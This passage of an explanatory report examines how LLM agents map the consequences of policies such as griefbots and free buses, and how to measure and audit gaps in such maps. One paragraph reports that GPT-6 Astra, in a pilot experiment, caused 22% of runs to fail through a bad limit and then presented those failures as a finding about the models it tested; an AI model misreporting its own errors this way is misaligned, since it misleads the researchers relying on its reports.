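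Asking a model to be original in general seems to work differently from naming a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to avoid what most language models would write. The strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. If consequence maps behave the same way, asking for "unexpected" consequences would make the most common kinds less dominant without adding the missing ones.

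### What the filters remove

The filters in the six-agent pipeline seem to have removed little by mistake. To check the sorting step, three of the researchers labelled all 75 consequences from one run by hand. The agents had kept all 25 that the researchers considered risks and two they considered unclear. The pipeline dropped the other 48 by design, because the researchers were looking for risks. Dropping non-risks would be a poor rule for mapping the consequences of free buses, where a benefit such as "more people ride" is also the first step towards overcrowding.

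Removing duplicates also had little effect. In the chatbot run, it cut only the two risks most similar to other entries. Filters can't explain the environmental gap, because environmental effects were already rare in the unfiltered lists.

Other systems may filter more strictly. Deleting any entry whose embedding is too close to another's can remove distinct ideas and keep duplicates, because embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71 between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, but only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit. A cut-off of 0.7 would have deleted one of the two products and kept both pieces of advice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among answers to the open-ended requests in Jiang's collection, more than half of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.7.

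Keeping only the consequences that at least two agents list would be even worse. If each of six agents has a 10% chance of writing a consequence, at least one will write it 47% of the time, but two or more will do so only 11% of the time. A consequence that each agent writes 80% of the time would almost always pass. The rule would remove entries that only one agent thought of, whether or not they are sound. These are predictions about how both filters would behave, not measurements from a consequence map.

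### Are the newest models less repetitive?

The evidence so far gives little reason to think this problem is disappearing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and mapping consequences is very open-ended. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then settled on the first explanation available and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

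A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the group's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. Planning research differs from tracing consequences, but an agent with these habits would probably list familiar first-order consequences and stop there.

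Agents don't necessarily look further ahead when they can. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents simulate an action before taking it, in tasks such as grid puzzles and moving objects with a robot arm. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and those that used it sometimes considered only one possible future. The study tested models up to GPT-5, on tasks very different from policy analysis.

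Deng and colleagues repeated their fitness experiment with gpt-5.6-sol, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, and found that its first ideas were less varied than those of GPT-4o or people. Ten first ideas from separate sessions covered 4.22 categories on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o and 14.29 for people. Each idea has three categories, so ten identical ideas would cover 3. The newer model was also no better at moving away from its first idea within a session. Deng and colleagues suggest that training models to be reliable and follow instructions may be narrowing the range of first ideas further, but they did not test this.

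## Why can a long and varied list still hide a gap?

A model can fill pages by repeating the same few ideas. Researchers usually judge the breadth of such a list by counting the entries, scoring how evenly they spread over categories, checking whether more runs add anything new, or having people rate each entry. These measures are easy to use because they don't require a reference list, but without one they can't show what is missing. Fröhling and colleagues used all of them on lists with no environmental risks, and published enough data to show how a list can score well on each measure while a whole category is empty.

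### Thirty-one risks, five endings

The agents' printed list for the griefbot, the chatbot that imitates a dead relative, has 31 risks. Each is a short chain in which something changes in society and this leads to a further impact. Sorted by where the chain ends up, the 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Where the chain ends | Risks | One of them, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| People become lonelier, more dependent on AI or more divided, and old customs fade | 9 | Families quarrel over AI, and social tension rises |
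| Mental health care becomes overstretched, costlier or worse | 7 | Treatment works less well, and people take longer to recover |
| Companies, trade or AI development suffer | 7 | Distressed employees get less done, and markets lose money |
| Legal disputes multiply and regulation breaks down | 5 | Courts have too many cases about AI avatars |
| Digital services become less safe, and people trust them less | 3 | Criminals commit fraud with AI avatars |

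Seven of the 31 are versions of strained mental health care. In two, demand for care rises and puts pressure on the services. In another two, spending rises. The other three are less effective treatment, services overburdened by people who depend on AI, and disruption to community services. The last fits less well because its chain ends in changed support networks. The step that removed duplicates kept all seven because it deleted only entries with exactly the same meaning.

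This grouping is a judgement. A health ministry might well want to keep cost, demand and quality apart, and someone else would divide the other groups differently. But no grouping of these 31 risks would include one specialist's question about who will arrange the funeral.

The human lists also shrink when similar risks are grouped. Of the 18 griefbot risks printed for people who worked without AI, 12 describe a bereaved user who copes badly or withdraws from others, and three are about damage to the memory of the dead person. The other three are blunt entries, such as "society could collapse", and each is its own kind. That makes five kinds, the same number as for the agents, so the agents' lead of 31 risks to 18 disappears at this level of detail. A finer grouping might restore some of it.

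The average similarity between entries hardly changes when a list contains a cluster of repeated ones. Fröhling and colleagues used embeddings to measure this average for the risks from one chatbot run. It was 0.342 before they removed duplicates and 0.336 afterwards, which suggests a varied list. But thirty-one risks make 465 pairs, and the seven about mental health care account for only 21 of them. If those seven were word-for-word identical and every other pair had a similarity of 0.34, the average would still be only 0.37.

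A longer list doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of consequences. In the ten-run trials, GPT-5's lists were much longer than GPT-4.1 mini's, but both models mostly left out environmental impacts.

### An even spread with an empty category

To measure variety, Fröhling and colleagues used the Shannon diversity index, which is higher when a list spreads more evenly over its categories. With the six PESTEL categories, the normalised version is

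$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the list in category $i$. An empty category adds nothing to the sum. A list with everything in one category scores 0, and a list with a sixth of its entries in each scores 1. The first two lists in this table are invented, and the other two are the agents' lists:

| List | Political | Economic | Social | Technological | Environmental | Legal | Score |
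|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over five categories | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0.90 |
| Half in one category | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.84 |
| Death app | 19% | 4% | 42% | 8% | 0 | 27% | 0.76 |
| Griefbot | 3% | 9% | 44% | 9% | 0 | 34% | 0.71 |

The list with nothing about the environment scores higher than the one that covers every category. Its score is $\ln 5 / \ln 6$, so an otherwise even list loses only about a tenth of the maximum score when one category is empty. The death app's list had the highest score of the agents' four lists, and it also included no environmental risks.

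The formula doesn't depend on which category is empty, either. If the griefbot's list had 14 environmental risks and no social ones, it would score the same.

Labelling errors can affect the score as much as a real gap does. Adding one environmental risk to the griefbot's list would raise its score from 0.71 to 0.77. Moving two of its social risks to the political category would raise it to 0.78, although nobody would have added anything. Such moves are quite possible. When one of the researchers labelled 25 chatbot risks by hand, the model's labels matched well but not perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines wrongly assigned and wrongly withheld labels, and 1 is a perfect match.)

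A list can score as varied even if all its risks concern one problem, because the category definitions overlap. The labelling prompt put the government's impact on health under "political", health consciousness under "social", and health and safety under "legal". A list of only three risks, all about strained mental health care, would score 0.61 for variety if their wording put one in each of these categories. The agents' chatbot list, with 25 risks, scored 0.62. Fröhling's paper doesn't give the label of each risk, so it's unclear how often this overlap raised the agents' scores.

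The index summarizes reasonably well how lopsided a list is, and it correctly shows that the toy's list (0.42) is the most lopsided of the four. A reader looking for gaps needs the six counts instead. Fröhling and colleagues print them beside the score, so the zero is easy to find.

### When new runs stop adding anything

An obvious way to look for missed consequences is to run the agents again. After a while, new runs mostly repeat old entries, which is called saturation. In the futures wheel experiment, the number of different risks began to level off after about 20 runs, which Fröhling and colleagues took to suggest "a reliable balance between diversity and saturation".

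What runs out at that point is the model's repertoire, while the world may have plenty of consequences left. Suppose griefbots have 200 consequences worth knowing. The model writes 120 of them often, each in 20% of runs, and the other 80 hardly ever, each in one run out of a thousand. On average, repeated runs would then find this many:

| Runs | Different consequences found | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
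| 10 | 108 | 92 |
| 20 | 120 | 80 |
| 30 | 122 | 78 |

The last ten runs add only two consequences, so a researcher would sensibly stop. The list would still lack 78, and finding even half of the 80 rare ones would take about 700 runs. The researcher couldn't tell from the curve alone that griefbots had more than 122 consequences. Statistical estimates of the number of unlisted items have the same problem when a model almost never writes those items.

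The repertoire also depends on the prompt. GPT-4, for example, wrote about copyright only after the prompt named it. A flat curve therefore shows only that this prompt has stopped producing anything new, and a different prompt might still produce more.

High similarity between runs can be misread in the same way. For each run, Fröhling and colleagues counted the risks in each PESTEL category and compared the counts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two runs have the same proportions. The average was above 0.95, which they presented as evidence of consistent coverage. Coverage was consistent, but it can be consistent even when every run leaves the same category empty.

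The measure would also barely change if the gap were filled. If a second griefbot run had the same counts as the published list plus three environmental risks, the similarity between the two would be 0.99.

### What people notice when a branch is missing

Rating each entry on a list can't show what is missing, and omissions can even raise the average. For example, if 30 risks have an average severity of 3.7 out of 5, deleting ten that average 3.4 raises the average to 3.85. The list then looks more serious, even though it has lost a third of its entries.

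An experiment gives reason to doubt that people who read a whole list would notice if something important were missing. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a study they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

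They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each branch had caused. One group saw the full tree. The other two groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. Anyone who noticed the omission should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The instructions even warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Later, the researchers gave the task to professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

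| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The second group of students saw a tree without the battery, the cause that people with the full tree blamed most often, but still put less than a quarter of the delays under "other". In the first group, the missing branches should have added 39 percentage points to "other", but the increase was about 6. The students assigned the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

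Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. But the groups were small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still failed to adjust completely.

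A second study by the original team replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought cars were less likely overall to fail to start. If consequence maps work the same way, a reader who sees a map without an environmental branch may overlook the product's effect on the environment and also conclude that the product is safer.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people find it hard to think of unlisted causes, are unsure which causes belong to which branch, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes instead that people start by giving every listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. If so, "other" would start at one seventh (14%) on the full tree and one quarter (25%) on the shortened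 one, and people would have to adjust a long way to reach 47% or 61%. The paper's five studies found that knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

If this explanation is right, repetition would also be a problem. A reader who weighted the 31 griefbot risks equally would give mental health care 23% of the weight (7 of 31). Merging those seven entries into one would reduce that to 4% (1 of 25). Nobody has tested this on a consequence map.

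The evidence for equal shares has held up fairly well. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four studies of a closely related effect with 603 Americans. In one type of question, people estimate either the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two options, or the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The wording changed most estimates in the expected direction, though by less than in the original studies. It did not consistently change which of two options people chose when some participants would receive a real reward. Ding and Feldman didn't use a fault tree, so their study supports one explanation of the 1978 result but doesn't replicate it.

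Estimating why cars break down involves dividing up percentages, but people reading a consequence map usually judge its entries. The interviews in the futures wheel experiment are closer to that task. The specialists called the agents' lists comprehensive. Fröhling and colleagues report that this was partly because the lists contained the general problems the specialists already expected, such as bias in education and healthcare. Yet when the researchers asked what was missing, the specialists named 19 more risks.

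These responses don't contradict each other. A list can seem complete because it matches what its reader has in mind, and a direct question about gaps makes the reader search for more. The researchers never asked the students and mechanics such a question. If they had asked for a cause that wasn't on the tree, many participants would presumably have thought of the battery. So a reviewer's general impression that a map is complete isn't evidence that it is.

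### What a count is good for

A broad list is still useful. Several specialists said that starting from a list reduced the "blank-page problem" and left them more energy to filter risks, rank them and put them in context. Even an incomplete list can help this way. An entry too vague to act on can remind a doctor of a particular patient, and a longer list gives more of these reminders.

It is less clear whether a list also helps people find what it lacks. The fault tree results suggest that it could make them search less, and Fröhling and colleagues warn that ready-made suggestions may narrow people's brainstorming. All seven specialists saw the agents' risks before they named the missing ones. No comparison group started from a blank page, so nobody can say whether seeing the list changed how many additions the specialists thought of.

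Counts are a fair way to compare effort if the same rules apply to everyone. If someone gives six people and six agents the same task and removes duplicates from both lists in the same way, they can reasonably report that the agents produced 31 risks and the people 18. A buyer could also use counts to decide whether GPT-5's longer lists are worth roughly 75 times the cost per run. Counts from different studies are much harder to compare, because each study has its own rules for when two entries are the same and how finely to divide a chain.

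If a saturation curve shows that runs after the twentieth add almost nothing new, the money is better spent on a different prompt or an interview with someone who knows the subject.

Counts can also help identify a broken run. In the trials, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 81 consequences per run with a standard deviation of 9, so a run that returned 40 would be more than four standard deviations below average. The likely cause would be a technical fault, such as a missing answer from one agent, and the researcher should repeat the run before interpreting its omissions.

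## How can a consequence map be checked for missing entries?

Suppose a city has used agents to map the effects of making its buses free. To find out what the map lacks, an auditor could collect effects from people who haven't seen it, check which of them it contains, and then look for whole kinds of effect that are missing. (The figures for this city are invented.)

### Collecting a reference list

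The auditor should finish the reference list before its contributors see the map. Otherwise they may search less widely, as people did when they saw a shortened fault tree. Four sources are worth trying, and each has gaps of its own:

| Source | What it could add for free buses | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop whose participants have not seen the map | Overcrowding, lost fare income, fewer cars | Effects outside the participants' own work and experience |
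| Incident and complaint records from a city that already has free buses | Full buses, fights, people sleeping on board | Benefits, slow effects and anything nobody reports |
| Past assessments of fare changes | Changes in ridership, income and emissions | Anything for which the assessment form had no heading |
| Affected groups, such as night-shift workers and wheelchair users | A cancelled last bus, a wheelchair space that is always full | Effects too thinly spread for anyone to notice, such as slightly cleaner air |

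The last column contains reasonable guesses, not measurements. The auditor should note the source of each entry, so that anyone can later see whether the map mainly missed effects that night workers mentioned or effects listed in past assessments. If an effect is missing from all four sources, this check won't show that the map left it out.

A workshop's results also depend on who attends. Zhou and colleagues used a reference list of 244 risks of a companion chatbot, which 45 AI practitioners had written in eight workshops without a starting list. All 45 had university degrees and used such chatbots. They may well have thought less about harms to people who never use one, such as the partner of a heavy user.

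### Deciding what counts as a match

Checking a map of 200 entries against 100 reference entries by hand would mean comparing 20,000 pairs. To narrow this kind of comparison, Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to find the five model-written risks most similar to each human-written one. People then judged those pairs and found a match for 44% of the human-written risks.

People need to make the final decision because similar wording can hide a different effect. Suppose a hospital worker contributed this entry: "The agency cuts late buses to save money, and nurses can't get home." The search might return these candidates:

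| Entry on the map | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Night routes close for lack of money, and shift workers are stranded | Full match | Same cause, same people, same harm |
| The agency cuts routes | Partial match | Nothing about who suffers |
| Workers without cars lose access to jobs | Partial match | Nothing about night buses |
| Free night buses help nurses get home | No match | The opposite effect |

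It is best to report full and partial matches separately. If the map fully matches 45 of the 100 reference entries and partially matches another 25, recall is 45% by the strict rule and 70% by the lenient one. A large difference between the two means that the map includes many effects without fully specifying them.

Zhou and colleagues allowed one map entry to match several reference entries. This makes sense when the entry describes several effects, but a vague entry such as "vulnerable groups lose out" could match a dozen. The auditor can require a full match to name the people and the mechanism, and can also report how many different map entries produced the matches. If several map entries match the same reference entry, that reference entry counts once.

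The search may miss a match that uses different words. To check, someone should read the whole map for each of 20 reference entries without a match. If they find several matches, the search needs to return more than five candidates. Two people should also judge the pairs independently, because a verdict of "partial" is easy to dispute.

### Recall by kind of effect

A single recall figure can hide a large gap, as with the hazards at the boundaries between components. In *PPCR-IM*, Song and Li (2026) compiled 1,027 policy episodes, mostly from the United States, Japan and Europe, and a list of 19 indicators such as growth, employment and debt. For each policy, they recorded which indicators the government had emphasised and which others expert annotators considered relevant. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, identified 85% of the emphasised indicators but only 35% of the other relevant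 ones.

This result also shows the danger of checking a map only against official documents. A city that audited its map against its own press releases would get a figure closer to 85%. The annotators' judgements may also be wrong, since Song and Li didn't check them against what the policies later caused.

Song and Li's own system did better, with 90% and 60%, but they report no measure of false positives. With only 19 indicators, a system could get 100% on both measures by selecting all of them. In *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, Shu (2026) coded 96 public policies for seven kinds of second order effect, such as people gaming the rules or costs shifting to someone else. A rule-based program that named all seven kinds every time had perfect recall, but its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 42%. When it could name only two kinds per policy, recall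 fell to 74% and precision rose to 79%. No outside experts checked the coding, but a system that names every possible item will get perfect recall against any reference list.

For an open-ended map, measuring precision also requires people who know the subject to judge the entries that aren't on the reference list.

For free buses, the auditor could report recall separately for delayed, diffuse and cross-domain effects, and for benefits and harms. Some of these groups will be small, which makes their recall uncertain. If the map contains one of five delayed effects, recall is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Reporting "1 of 5" is more honest than reporting "20%" because it shows the sample size. Pooling several maps by the same model gives a more precise estimate of that model's recall.

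### A coverage table and its empty cells

A coverage table can reveal a kind of effect that is missing from both the map and the reference list. It crosses the domain of each effect with its delay, who bears it, and whether it is good or bad. With six domains, three periods, three groups of people and two directions, the full table has 108 cells. Most would be empty on any map, so the auditor should start with something coarser and write the affected people into the cells:

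| Domain | First year, good | First year, bad | Later, good | Later, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Riders keep their fares | The agency loses income | The city buys no new ticket machines | Empty |
| Travel | Riders board faster | Full buses leave riders behind | Empty | Night workers lose their routes |
| Health | Empty | Empty | Empty | Former walkers develop heart disease |
| Environment | Residents breathe slightly cleaner air | Empty | Empty | Empty |
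| Work | Shops hire staff | Ticket inspectors lose their jobs | Empty | Empty |

Ten of the 20 cells are empty. For each one, the auditor should ask someone to write the most plausible effect they can, including who bears it and every step that leads to it from free fares. Then somebody who would know should check it. Three of the empty cells might turn out like this:

- **Health, first year, good.** Patients who couldn't afford the fare might keep more of their hospital appointments. The hospital already records missed appointments, so it can check. If they fall, the map overlooked a benefit.
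- **Environment, later, bad.** The agency might build a new depot on a green field to house extra buses. If the city has no plans to buy more buses, the cell is rightly empty. The auditor should write down that assumption, because the cell needs another look if the fleet grows.
- **Money, later, bad.** Rents might rise along the most frequent routes, at the expense of tenants. If nobody can say whether this would happen, the effect belongs on the map with a question mark.

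Requiring a mechanism for each entry is important because a model or a determined participant can write something in any cell. "Free buses cause long-term environmental damage" would fill a gap in the table but give the city no useful information.

Filled cells need checking too. The table has an entry for crowded buses, but it doesn't mention bus drivers or the wheelchair user who can't board a crowded bus. A second table with one row per affected group would make both omissions obvious.

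If the same cell is empty on every map a model draws, the auditor can test it with a change that certainly has an effect there. For an empty environment cell, that change could be opening a coal mine. If the cell stays empty, the prompt or the model is suppressing that kind of effect. If the model fills it, the earlier gap may reflect a judgement that buses have no such effect, and the auditor has to check that judgement against the evidence.

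### Backtesting on past policies

The auditor can also backtest the model by trying it on a past policy whose effects researchers have since documented. Tallinn's free fares, which began in 2013, would be a good case. A map drawn from what people knew in 2012 should ideally include the later fall in walking.

Some recent studies do part of this. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asks models and 12 human forecasters 40 questions about the effects of five policy changes at Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. Using the policy text and data from before the change, they predict whether measures of activity will rise, fall or stay within 20% of a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the policy. Because the questions name the measures, a model can't leave one out. A test of omissions would have to withhold the measures and check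 which ones the model named without prompting.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) compares models' answers with published findings about policies and reports that models systematically fail on the counter-intuitive findings. A backtest should therefore include some surprising effects. A model could pass a test of only obvious effects, such as higher ridership after free fares, without much foresight.

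The main problem with backtesting is leakage. A current model has probably read about Tallinn, so it may remember the fall in walking instead of working it out. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, studied how leakage distorts yes-or-no forecasts. In their model of the problem, remembered information moves a forecast some fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome. The squared error then falls by a share of

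$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

so moving halfway removes 75% of the error. Even a faint memory can make a forecaster look skilled. The formula doesn't apply directly to a consequence map, which usually has no probabilities, but a vague memory could similarly be enough to prompt an entry. Zhang and Stadie also find that leakage is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that the training text covered well. The surprising effects that a good backtest needs are therefore also the easiest to contaminate.

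Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end doesn't work as a test for leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after the models' training. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by a margin that would normally count as evidence of leakage, because models have more information about the world close to the end of their training data.

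Their remedy is to use an outside reference, such as a second model that can't have seen the answers. Suppose the newer of two models trained on text up to the end of 2025 and the older one on text up to the end of 2023. The auditor sorts documented effects by when researchers published them:

| Effects published in | Recall of newer model | Recall of older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
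| 2026 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Neither model can have read about the effects published in 2026, so the newer model's 10-point lead on those effects reflects ability. The additional 15 points on the earlier effects suggest leakage, and subtracting them gives the newer model an adjusted recall of 55% on those effects. This assumes that the two models' recall would otherwise fall at the same rate on later effects. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overstates the leakage.

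Telling a model to forget everything after 2012 is not a reliable alternative. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts work especially badly when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model might avoid mentioning any study of Tallinn and still list "people walk less" because one was in its training data.

Web search can make a model rely more on later information, even with a date filter. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of the reasoning behind three models' forecasts relied on such information. The share was 1% to 5% when the models had only an instruction about the date, and 5% to 13% when they used date-filtered search. Date filters can fail because some pages carry the wrong date and others change after publication. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three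 defences to the date filter: a model that screens the search results for leaks, limits on the dates that other tools can return, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. For a consequence map, it is simpler to turn search off and supply a fixed set of old documents.

Training can also help. In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) trained two models to use only evidence from before a given date, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But this method and the previous one rely on finding claims that nobody could have known at the time. An entry like "people walk less" has no date, and someone could have guessed it in 2012, so a checker can't tell whether the model remembered it.

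### Models that have never read the answer

Training a model only on old text avoids most of this hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes several such projects, including families of models with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. A model with a 2012 cutoff could map the consequences of Tallinn's free fares without knowing what happened.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. The model would suit a test on mapping the consequences of leaded petrol, which companies began selling in the 1920s. The effects on children's brains were delayed, diffuse and far removed from engine design, and researchers documented them decades later. Some doctors had already warned about lead in the 1920s, so the old text does contain clues.

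talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* also describes a twin model trained on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of training computation. An auditor could give both models the same description of leaded petrol. If only the twin listed the harm to children, it might already have known about that harm from its training text, but the modern text might also have taught it more about tracing consequences in general.

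Collections of old text can contain later material. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions that talkie has some knowledge of the president in 1936, and that a model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". These models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so a poor map from talkie would be weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. None of these works has a model draw a consequence map, so the test on Tallinn or leaded petrol remains to be done.

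Even a clean backtest can only include effects that somebody studied. It also can't prove an entry wrong just because the effect never occurred. If Tallinn's government replaced the lost fares, service cuts may still have been a real danger that belonged on the map.

### Can a model do the audit?

Several experiments suggest that asking another model what is missing from the finished map is a poor check, even when the answer is in the model's input.

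*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The score penalised both missed lines and wrongly named ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the consequence maps in the futures wheel experiment, averaged 36%. When the task was instead to find foreign lines inserted into poems, all three models tested scored nearly 99.5%. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by about 36% on average, which fits the paper's explanation that models have trouble attending to a gap because it contains no text.

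These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But checking a consequence map for missing entries is harder, because there is no complete original to compare it with.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested something closer to a real audit. They gave a model the transcript of a medical consultation and asked it to judge a note written from it. Across eight versions of the judge, notes with added or altered content were rated below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time (counting ties as half, so chance is 50%). Notes with a missing fact were rated lower only 50% to 63% of the time. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't make the judges usable.

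It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A pipeline built this way caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room to reason caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%, so both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. For the bus map, the same approach means it is better to ask whether the map includes an effect on night workers than to ask whether anything is missing.

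Someone still has to supply the list, because no document contains all the consequences of free buses the way the transcript in the medical test contained every missing fact. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) used hospital records to train a program to recognize which sentences clinicians usually include in a summary. The program then flagged important sentences that a model's summary left out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. A city could similarly train a program on old transport assessments, but the program would miss the kinds of consequences that planners have always overlooked.

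A model can do much of the routine work of an audit, such as searching for matches, sorting entries into the coverage table and checking the map against a list. Its suggestions for missing entries are worth reading, but if it suggests none, that is not evidence that the map is complete.

### Deleting branches on purpose

Before relying on any auditor, human or model, a city can test it by deleting known branches from a map and counting how many the auditor restores.

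*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test like this on lists of words with a given meaning. The researchers removed two correct words from each list and asked a model to repair it. Two small open models restored 10% and 15% of the missing words, although they caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words that the researchers had added. A larger version restored 38%, but also added more than five unsupported words to each list that was already complete.

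GPT-5.1 restored 57% of the missing words in a similar test. But it also added words to 84% of the complete lists, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it couldn't reliably detect omissions. The comparison is harsh, because any addition to a complete list counted as a false alarm, while a restoration had to name the exact missing word. The dictionary behind the lists is also incomplete, so some of the additions counted as false may have been correct. When GPT-5.1 was given all the candidate words and a simple rule for choosing among them, it restored 64% and added words to 54% of the complete lists. Such a test needs complete lists, because a high restoration rate may only mean that the auditor adds a lot.

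For the bus map, the test could work like this:

1. Choose 16 well-supported branches of different kinds, such as cleaner air, heart disease and people sheltering on night buses. Take them from people's lists where possible, because a model may easily restore something it wrote itself.
2. Make eight copies of the map and delete two branches from each, along with everything that follows from them. Leave four more copies complete.
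3. Search the altered copies for traces. If "cleaner air" is gone but "fewer asthma attacks" remains, the auditor has a clue. Fox and colleagues managed to remove every trace of a fact in only 71 of 126 attempts.
4. Ask the auditor to add up to ten missing effects to each copy, without saying which copies are complete.
5. Have someone who doesn't know what was deleted match the additions to the 16 branches, using the same rules as before.

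Suppose two auditors get these results:

| Auditor | Branches restored | Additions per altered copy | Additions per complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 16 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 6 of 16 | 3 | 1 |

Auditors A and B each restored six deleted branches, but a reader had to go through 72 additions to find them in A's output and only 24 in B's. Auditor A wrote nine additions whether or not anything was missing, so it was probably just brainstorming. Auditor B added more when there was a gap. Some of the other additions may be good ideas, so people should judge them before calling them false alarms.

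The restored branches should then be sorted by kind. An auditor that restores every financial effect but no delayed ones can't check for missing delayed effects, which is where help is most needed. The test also covers only effects that somebody has already thought of, and even an auditor with a perfect score will probably do worse on effects that nobody has thought of.

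## How can one estimate the consequences that nobody has listed?

An audit compares a map with a reference list, but some consequences will be on neither. The overlap between the map and the list gives a rough idea of how many. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have tags, most of the fish in the lake have probably never been caught.

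### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose agents list 60 consequences of free buses. A workshop that hasn't seen their list comes up with 30, of which 12 are also on the agents' list. The agents therefore found 40% of what the workshop found. If the workshop's list is a fair sample of all the consequences, the agents also found about 40% of the total, which would be 150. Chapman's formula adjusts this estimate because the simple version is biased when lists are short:

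$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of items on the two lists, $m$ is the number they share, and $N$ is the estimated total, including items on neither list. For the buses, $N$ is 61 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 144. The two lists together contain 78 different consequences (60 + 30 − 12), or 54% of the estimated total.

A common 95% interval for the total is $N \pm 1.96\sqrt{v}$, where

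$$v = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

This gives 93 to 196, so the 78 consequences could be anything from 40% to 84% of the total.

A map's recall against an independent list is also an estimate of how complete the map is. For example, if the model and the practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' experiment missed risks independently of each other, the 44% match means that the model found about 44% of all the risks, including those that nobody listed.

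Now suppose the city skips the workshop and runs the agents twice. Each run lists 60 consequences, and the runs share 50. Together they contain 70 different consequences, and the formula gives a total of about 72, so the map looks 97% complete. The interval is much narrower, with an upper end of 75.

This result is falsely reassuring, because two runs of one model tend to leave out the same things. Suppose free buses have 144 consequences, and the model lists each of 72 of them in five runs out of six but never lists the other 72. On average, two runs would then list 60 consequences each and share 50, as in the example. The formula would give 72, which is the number of consequences this model ever lists in response to this prompt, but the city wanted the total, which is 144.

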